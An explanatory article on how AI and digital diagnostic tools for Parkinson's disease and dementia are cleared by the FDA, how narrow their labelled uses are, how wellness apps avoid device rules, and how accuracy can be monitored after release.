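A tool's intended use determines who must be in its validation study. On 3 April 2026, the FDA granted De Novo classification to neuropacs, which analyses diffusion MRI, a scan of how water moves through brain tissue. In *UF research helps establish new FDA pathway for Parkinson’s diagnostics*, Katz (2026) credits a federally funded study led by University of Florida researchers. The software helps specialists tell Parkinson's disease from similar disorders such as multiple system atrophy, according to BriefGlance's *FDA Clears AI Tool to Sharpen Parkinsonian Syndrome Diagnosis* (2026). Patients with those disorders are the right people to test that claim on, but their scans cannot show how often the software would be wrong about a healthy 80-year-old.

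Roche's Elecsys pTau181 blood test is a useful comparison, although it does not use AI. In October 2025 the FDA cleared it for adults of 55 and over with signs or symptoms of cognitive decline. Patient Care's *First Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis Cleared by FDA* (2025) reports that the supporting study had 312 participants at several centres. If a fifth of them had Alzheimer's, there were about 62 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points. A study of that size is respectable for a test used in the first assessment of people with symptoms, but too small for one used to screen people without symptoms.

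Other labels are just as narrow. VoxNeuro's software scores cognition from the brain's electrical responses during tasks. *FDA Clears VoxNeuro's EEG-Based Cognitive Assessment Software* (Meglio, 2026) reports that the clearance covers adults aged 18 to 70 and rules out use as a standalone diagnosis. Most people with dementia are over 70. *Smartphone-Based Tremor Monitoring System For People with Parkinson’s Cleared by FDA* (Practical Neurology, 2025) describes a phone test that the FDA cleared to measure tremor in people with mild to moderate Parkinson's disease. The company's wider platform also records speech, memory and movement, and a buyer could easily assume that the clearance covers those too. Empatica's wearable system, which the FDA cleared in August 2026, likewise tracks symptoms in people who already have the disease (Practical Neurology, *Wearable Platform Cleared for Parkinson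 Disease Symptom Monitoring*, 2026).

The closest thing to a screening tool is an older test, CognICA. It takes five minutes on an iPad and is meant for the early detection of dementia. It has FDA clearance and a CE mark, and British health services have used it, according to The Hospitalist. Byeon lists two studies of the test, under its research name ICA, with 230 and 99 participants.

Wellness products need none of this evidence. US law does not treat software as a medical device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it has no connection with diagnosing or treating disease, and European rules make a similar exception. The maker's claims therefore matter more than the technology. An app that scores a daily word game "to keep your mind active" can go on sale without being tested on patients. If the company advertises the same score as a sign of early dementia, the app becomes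 a medical device. Even without that claim, many customers will read the score as a sign of dementia, and they will have no sensitivity or specificity figures to judge it by.

### Checks after release

A tool's accuracy can change after release as patients, phones or clinical habits shift. The easiest check is to count flags. A service that tests 2,000 people a month with the speech test expects about 175 flags, and chance alone will usually keep the number between 150 and 200. If specificity falls from 95% to 92%, flags rise to about 232, and the service will notice within a month. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, flags drop only to 155, which is still within the usual range.

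To find missed cases, the service has to examine people whom the tool did not flag. If it examines 100 of them at random each month, it will find about 13 cases a year while the tool works as designed and about 26 after the fall in sensitivity. Linking the tool's results to later diagnoses is cheaper but slower.

Software updates need their own test. The developer can keep the validation study's original recordings, run the old and new versions on them, and review every person whose flag changes. The recordings must be raw audio, because a change in processing alone can shift the scores, as Shukla and colleagues believe happened with their voice model. Old recordings can't show how a new microphone affects the scores, so some volunteers must speak into the old and new devices at once. The FDA lets a maker file a plan for future changes with its original application, and changes within an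 authorised plan need no new submission.

Regulators can also ask for evidence from everyday use. The BrainSee test predicts progression to Alzheimer's dementia, and its maker, Darmiyan, has FDA approval for a study of patients at community clinics and hospitals. Any licensed physician in the United States can already prescribe BrainSee, so some patients in everyday care will receive results before that study is finished.

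The practice should record whether each flag was confirmed, refuted or never followed up. These records measure precision in real use, but they are dangerous as training data because people whose decline the tool missed are recorded in them as healthy. The developer should retrain the tool only on data from people whom doctors examined whether or not the tool flagged them.
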